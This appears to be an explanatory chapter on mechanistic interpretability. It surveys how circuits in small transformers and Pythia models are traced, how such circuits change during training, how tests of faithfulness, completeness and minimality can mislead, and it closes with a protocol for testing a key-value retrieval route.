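In *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, Alex compared six runs of a model with two layers and two heads per layer. A typical prompt is "Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Sera linen ; Q Ivo", and the answer is "cedar". Three runs used a curriculum that began with two pairs per prompt and later moved to three. The others used three pairs throughout. Each condition used the same three seeds and lasted 150 epochs.

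The table gives the epoch at which each measure first passed its threshold. "Correct answers" means 90% accuracy on validation prompts. "Routing" and "copying" are scores for the best head in each role, and "matching" measures whether the model causally uses the identity of the matching slot.

| Curriculum | Seed | Correct answers | Copying | Routing | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 28 | 31 | 114 | 99 |
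| Yes | 1 | 15 | 36 | 31 | 122 |
| Yes | 2 | 37 | 62 | Never | 40 |
| No | 0 | 12 | 93 | 122 | 57 |
| No | 1 | 17 | 1 | 17 | Never |
| No | 2 | 20 | 17 | 131 | Never |

In all six runs, the best routing head and the best copying head were in the second layer at the end of training. The order in which the measures passed their thresholds varied widely. Moving the thresholds up or down by 0.05 changed when some measures passed them, but not the overall pattern.

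The stable layer is not very surprising. A first-layer head can't match values to keys, so the final retrieval step in a two-layer model has to happen in the second layer unless the model finds a quite different solution. Alex similarly notes that four heads leave few places for a two-step computation.

The head numbers also change between seeds partly because they are arbitrary labels. Two heads in the same layer are interchangeable before training, since swapping all their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. If head 0 does the retrieval in one seed and head 1 does it in another, the two models may well use the same mechanism. A change of layer would be better evidence that the mechanism differs. *Reproducibility* hints at such a change in the three-layer key-value model, where the selected write path starts from a second-layer head in four seeds and a third-layer head in the fifth.

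Routing never passed its threshold before the model was answering correctly, and in three runs it passed 86 to 111 epochs later. The model may have used the same route all along while the routing head became more selective. This would happen slowly because a model that already answers correctly has little loss left to reduce, so its gradients are small. Alternatively, a cleaner route may have replaced an earlier one. Knowing when routing passed its threshold isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but ablating the same heads at several epochs could do so.

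Some roles appear to have moved between heads. The top copying head changed an average of 11 times per run with the curriculum and 3 times without it. The top routing head changed 12 times with the curriculum and 9 times without it. Some of these changes may have been between heads that did the job about equally well.

In an earlier pilot run, one handover coincided with a rapid rise in validation accuracy, from 39% at epoch 23 to 92% at epoch 28. At epoch 26, the highest copying score passed from a first-layer head to the second-layer head that was already the best at routing. From then on, a single head both found the right value and copied it. The handover may have contributed to the rise, but it can't explain all of it, because accuracy had already reached 72% by epoch 25.

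### A route that changes after the model has learned the task

The clearest case of replacement comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which follows verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and ten seeds of the smaller Pythia-410m. For example, the model must prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A pair of phrases counts as correct only if the model gets both right. The researchers used 400 pairs to find components and 192 others to test them.

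All the models learned the task early. Up to step 512 they always preferred the singular, so all scored below 2%. At step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten Pythia-410m models was 96.9%, and Pythia-1b reached 99.0%. At the end of training, step 143,000, the figures were slightly lower, at 91.7% and 94.8%. The errors at the end occurred when the second noun differed in number from the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet".

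The behaviour stayed fairly steady, but the heads producing it changed. Early in the training of Pythia-1b, two heads in the last layer, L15 H7 and L15 H2, carried almost all the information about number from the subject to the prediction position. By step 18,000, L13 H7 had become the most important head, and it stayed so until the end, with L15 H2 as a weaker second channel. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at step 143,000. Each comparison is within a single training run, so the arbitrary numbering of heads can't explain the changes.

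The researchers took the 32 highest-ranked neurons at each checkpoint and used routed sufficiency to estimate how much of each neuron's effect ran through L15 H7 or L13 H7. At first most worked through L15 H7, then many worked through both heads, and by the end most worked through L13 H7. The researchers describe this as the neurons following the heads, but the measured route would shift in the same way if the neurons' outputs stayed the same and L13 H7 learned to read a signal they were already writing.

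Some evidence suggests that the neurons stayed largely the same. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons at the subject position that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. In Pythia-1b this group had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the group at the end of training.

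Such groups generally became smaller after the models had learned the task, but not steadily. In Pythia-1b, the group was back up to 41 neurons at step 50,000. In two Pythia-410m seeds, the group grew sharply when the training loss spiked, at steps 83,000 and 123,000. The sizes are estimates, because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

For the final checkpoint of Pythia-1b, the researchers built a circuit from L13 H7 and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and respond mainly to plural nouns. The other eight are at the prediction position, in layers 14 and 15, and affect the choice of verb. Mean-ablating the circuit reduces the margin, the log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, from 3.48 to 0.76. Patching in the circuit's activations from the other sentence in the pair changes the margin to −2.29.

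| Part of the model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| L13 H7 and the 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| L13 H7 and all neurons in the same layers and positions | 83% | 88% |
| L13 H7 alone | 67% | 68% |
| One direction in L13 H7's value output | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 directions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

The 18 neurons do nearly as well as a set about 6,000 times as large. But blocking or patching just the one head that carries the subject's number produces most of the effect. Within that head, a single learned direction produces the whole effect, and the remaining directions slightly reduce it.

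The circuit also works on some sentences unlike those used to find it. On 80 examples adapted from Wikipedia text, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. Both figures were at least 76% on sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, but the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

The researchers chose parts of this circuit by hand. They built it around L13 H7, although L15 H2 and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They left out the first MLP at the subject because ablating it disrupts the whole model. They added a few neurons to those that relevance patching had found, which gave 21 candidates, then dropped three whose removal made little difference. They describe the result as one sparse route, not the complete mechanism, and don't claim it is the smallest possible.

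The study doesn't explain why L13 H7 took over. The researchers hypothesise that a loose collection of useful features solves the task first, then acts as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised circuit. The new head's position may also matter, because a head in layer 13 leaves two more layers of MLPs to process its output than a head in layer 15 does, and the final circuit includes eight neurons in those layers. Neither idea has direct support yet. Applying the first-order measure to both heads between steps 2,000 and 18,000 would show whether the loss gradient strengthened L13 H7 directly, or whether something else, such as weight decay, weakened the older route.

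## How can a traced route be shown to be wrong?

A route is a claim about a model, so some possible measurement has to be able to contradict it. Researchers mostly test four properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the route reproduces the model's behaviour when the analyst ablates everything else.
- **Completeness:** nothing important for the behaviour lies outside the route.
- **Minimality:** the route has no idle parts.
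- **Transfer:** the route also explains examples and templates that the analyst didn't use to find it.

### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose a version of the key-value model has a lower head L that tags each value with its key. Two upper heads, U1 and U2, both rely on these tags, and either can fetch the answer almost perfectly alone. A fourth head, Z, does nothing. Here is how four proposed routes would fare in this invented model:

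| Proposed route | Works alone | Behaviour disappears without it | Removing any one part does damage | Matches the model when both lose U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, U1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| L, U1, U2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| L, U1, U2, Z | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| L | No | Yes | No | No |

Arora and colleagues test completeness by ablating the whole circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears. The route of L and U1 passes this test even though it leaves out U2, because removing L also disables U2. The stricter version from Wang and colleagues, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model, detects the omission.

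Adding U2 makes the route complete, but removing either upper head alone changes little. In a minimality test that removes one part at a time, U1 and U2 would therefore look as idle as Z. Blocking pairs of heads, as in the test for redundant routes, distinguishes U1 and U2 from Z.

A traced route may also fail to transfer to other kinds of input. Every entry in the table could hold on streams without overwrites and fail on streams with them. The circuit for the "Mary and John" task has this kind of problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which the circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

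### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three of these ideas into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on an input should be unrelated to the intact model's score.
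- **Minimality:** removing any link from the circuit should do more damage than removing a link from a random path added to it.

Two circuits written into a transformer by hand passed all three tests. Four circuits found in trained models did less well. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The "Mary and John" and "greater-than" circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. About half the links in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the "Mary and John" circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

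Despite these failures, both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's links. The equivalence test is also an odd measure of closeness, because a circuit that scored very slightly below the model on every input would fail, while one that made large errors in both directions equally often would pass. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data fail to reject the hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference.

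### Scores change with the ablation and the metric

A faithfulness score also depends on what the analyst substitutes for the excluded components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small changes in the ablation or the metric could change circuit scores considerably, partly because the ablation helps define the task. If zero ablation removes everything outside the "Mary and John" circuit, the circuit must contain whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

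A route specifies links, so the test should also keep only those links, rather than whole components. If a route includes the link from L to U1's keys, a test that keeps all of L's output also lets L's tags reach U2, which isn't on the route. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

The most detailed evidence is from October 2026, when Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*). They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, scoring each circuit's faithfulness by how close its output probabilities were to the model's on 100 prompts. They then judged each circuit's quality by how often it gave the model's answer on 100 other prompts, including when the model was wrong. For the greater-than task, they instead counted how often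 the circuit gave a valid later year.

Researchers tested faithfulness on circuits made by swapping some parts of published ones for other parts of the model. On the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs when the excluded links carried activations from another prompt, and in 53.4% when those links were set to zero (zero ablation). In the zero-ablation errors, the higher-scoring circuit was on average 26 points worse. Zero ablation did better than mean ablation when the published "Mary and John" circuit was compared with altered versions, giving the wrong order in 3.9% of pairs rather than 33.9%.

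The same thing happened with circuits from four automated methods. On four tasks in pretrained language models, the worse circuit got the better score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, even with activations from other prompts. Two other metrics, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, had similar error rates.

Many of these errors are small. In the experiment with altered circuits, the median loss from choosing the wrong circuit was 1 point when the ablation used activations from other prompts and 14 points when it used zeros. The standard of quality also depends on an ablation, because the circuit runs with activations from other prompts in the excluded links. The study therefore compares two imperfect measures, one of which is closer to what an analyst usually wants to know.

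Geng and colleagues blame the altered inputs that the ablation feeds to the circuit. They tested this on 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts, by restoring some of the excluded signals to their values in the intact model. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. A correction is unsurprising when 80% of the signals are restored, because that brings back most of the original model. But in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded links was enough, so a circuit's score can depend on a few inputs that its diagram leaves out.

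### What the benchmarks reward

Mueller and colleagues run a public leaderboard for their benchmark *MIB*, with a private test set so that researchers can't tune their methods to the examples that decide the ranking. A 2025 shared task used *MIB* and scored each method by the area under its curve of faithfulness against circuit size. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

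A method's high rank in *MIB* doesn't guarantee that it will find a good circuit on another task. EAP-IG, the gradient method that did best on average in *MIB*, did poorly when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on copying a sequence. They compared it with ACDC, which patches links one at a time and discards those with little effect. In their larger models, at equal circuit sizes, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy and EAP-IG's kept 2–15%. The area under a faithfulness curve is also subject to the ranking problem that Geng and colleagues describe.

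Published circuits aren't a safe standard for judging a tracing method either. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the published "Mary and John" circuit gave the model's answer on 99% of new prompts, but the published circuit for Python documentation did so on only 34%. A method could find exactly the published Python circuit and still explain little of what the model does.

### Can conflicting explanations pass every test?

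Even perfect scores might not be enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow a question from statistics: do the tests identify a unique explanation? Their argument that they don't has the following steps:

1. A mechanistic explanation states which algorithm a network runs and where in the network each step happens.
2. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they give different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places.
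3. Researchers accept an explanation when it passes their standard tests.
4. Conflicting explanations of the same network can pass those tests perfectly.
5. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the right one.

The experiments support the fourth step. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could do this in several ways. It could check for "at least one" and "not both", or for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

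The network is small enough that every possible circuit can be tested. With the rest of the network removed, 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the validation data. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates. The study also worked in the other direction, taking two algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. A match counted as perfect only if replacing those values always changed the network's output as the algorithm predicted. There were 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

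Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. But XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. It isn't obvious which trend matters more for a transformer with a richer task.

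Some people accept the whole argument but deny that it matters. They reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply works better for someone who wants to edit a model than for someone who wants to know how it computes an answer.

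Another reply to the third step is that the tests should be stricter. An explanation might have to account for every part of the network, including why the excluded parts don't matter. Choosing the smallest circuit is a simpler rule, but in these experiments it left more than one candidate. It would also be strange to reject a completely different account just because it needs one more neuron.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide evidence about the second and fourth steps in larger models. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence of either common or rare words. This gave 75 circuits. Two circuits from the same word-frequency range shared on average 79% of their combined links in the smallest model and 38% in the largest.

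Tests suggest that the models copy rare and common words in the same way, although some links were found for only one frequency range, which could easily lead a researcher to conclude otherwise. Those links helped on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on the range where they were found. In every model except the smallest, the links common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The computation also still worked when the researchers swapped internal representations between ranges. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue, and the tests detected the difference.

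So circuits can differ a great deal without being conflicting explanations in the sense of the second step. Much of the variation came from ACDC choosing among interchangeable links. Links between previous-token heads and induction heads were far more stable. This supports a claim such as "a previous-token head feeds an induction head", but weakens a claim that the model uses exactly these 400 links. It doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, because people could still disagree about which algorithm the shared links carry out.

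### Information that the model represents but doesn't use

Evidence from a probe is weaker than evidence from any of these circuit tests, because a model can represent a quantity without using it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give an unusually clear example. They trained a transformer with 10 layers to read a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and to output

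$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For instance, 100 is 144 in base 8, so the answer for $D = 1$ is 4. Three models trained from different seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they hadn't seen.

The formula suggests an algorithm that computes $B^D$, divides $N$ by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. Linear probes at the $D$ token seemed to support this, recovering $B^D$ almost perfectly and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. But some of these quantities were also easy to decode in networks with random weights, so a good probe score doesn't even show that training put the information there.

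To find out what the output positions read from the $D$ position, Darade and Thorat replaced its keys and values with those from another prompt, but only for attention from the output positions. If the output used $N/B^D$ from there, keys and values from a prompt with a different $N$ should change the answer.

| What differs in the other prompt | Keeps the original answer | Gives the other prompt's answer |
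|---|---|---|
| $N$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ only | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ only | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions therefore use this link to determine which digit to give, and don't use the quotient that a probe can read there. The study doesn't analyse the computation at the output positions, so the model might still compute a quotient at those positions.

A wider search supports the same account. Working backwards from the output, Darade and Thorat kept an attention link between two token positions only if blocking it lowered accuracy enough. This left 20% of the candidate links, counting each layer separately. With the rest blocked, accuracy on held-out prompts was 93.4%. In this circuit, $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output mostly separately and combine there.

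When layers are ignored, the three seeds' circuits contain 18 different links between positions, and all three share 17 of them. This agreement is much higher than studies of individual heads usually find, partly because any of 12 heads can carry a link between two positions. The circuit makes an error on 6.6% of prompts and the full model on about 0.2%, so the circuit is less faithful than its 93.4% accuracy may make it seem. Darade and Thorat claim only that the circuit is sufficient for most of the performance, not that it is minimal or unique.

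### Large weights that don't help

Reading a route from the weights carries a similar risk. The one-layer model from the Transformer Circuits Thread that completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E" has a direct weight from each input token to each output token. For the token "IN", the largest of these weights promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

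Such interference weights exist because many connections must share a residual stream with few dimensions. Strengthening a useful connection can also strengthen a useless one that shares its directions. The useless one does little harm if the effects of other paths outweigh it.

The researchers therefore measured two things besides size. A weight's helpfulness is how much the loss rises without it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, estimated as

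$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, E\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits and $p$ the model's probabilities. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.1%, its effectiveness on that input is about 0.002. A weight that adds only 1 to a token with a probability of 30% scores 0.105, about 50 times as much. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was roughly a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

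After the MLP was split into features, removing the least effective 70% of all such weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

A route can also look strong because the analyst has examined only part of it. One feature in this model responds to line breaks, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and this second contribution almost cancels the first.

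Interference could also inflate the composition ratio between two heads, so a high ratio is a reason to test the link by patching but can't replace that test. The share of useless weights may be quite different in deeper models.

### A protocol for the key-value task

The two-step route for the key-value task is still a hypothesis, and the model it concerns comes from Alex's one-person, unreviewed project. A fair test would begin with predictions that the analyst writes down before running anything. For the stream "W K00 V12 W K03 V04 R K00", the route makes these:

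| Intervention | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Swap what the lower head sends from positions 3 and 6 to the upper head's keys | V04 |
| Replace K00 with K03 in the upper head's query | V04 |
| Do both | V12 |
| Replace V12 with V31 in the upper head's value input at position 3 | V31 |

The third prediction is the least likely to hold by accident, because two interventions that merely damaged the model would do more harm together, while here the second should undo the first. The analyst should set the pass mark in advance, say 80% of reads, and record the upper head's attention as well as the answer in case a backup head hides the effect.

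The route as stated has no way to prefer the latest write, so after a single overwrite it should choose the stale value about half the time. If the traced heads alone do nearly as well as the full model on such reads, the analyst has found the right heads but is wrong about what they match.

The next step is to compare the heads with matched controls. Xu ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers, and the comparison made a large difference to the interpretation. On the greater-than task in Pythia 1B, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy by 69 points, while ablating random ones had no effect. On a sequence-continuation task in OLMo 1B, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating random ones also lowered it by 58 on average.

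Alex's model has four heads per layer, so a route with one head in each of two layers has only nine matched pairs, and the analyst can test them all. A pair chosen at random would rank first out of ten 10% of the time, so this measure can't provide strong evidence from one model, however large the effect is.

The route must be tested on different reads from those used to find it. These should include fresh key-value pairs, since Alex used the existing held-out pairs to choose the checkpoint. They should also include the longer streams on which the model often fails. On those streams, the route should be scored on agreement with the model's own answers, because a faithful route should make the same mistakes.

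Finally, the analyst should repeat the whole search on models trained from other seeds, identifying heads by what they do rather than by their index. If the route ranked first out of ten in each of five models, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only once in 100,000 times. If the route passed in three models and failed in two, the analyst should report all five results and trace the two exceptions separately.
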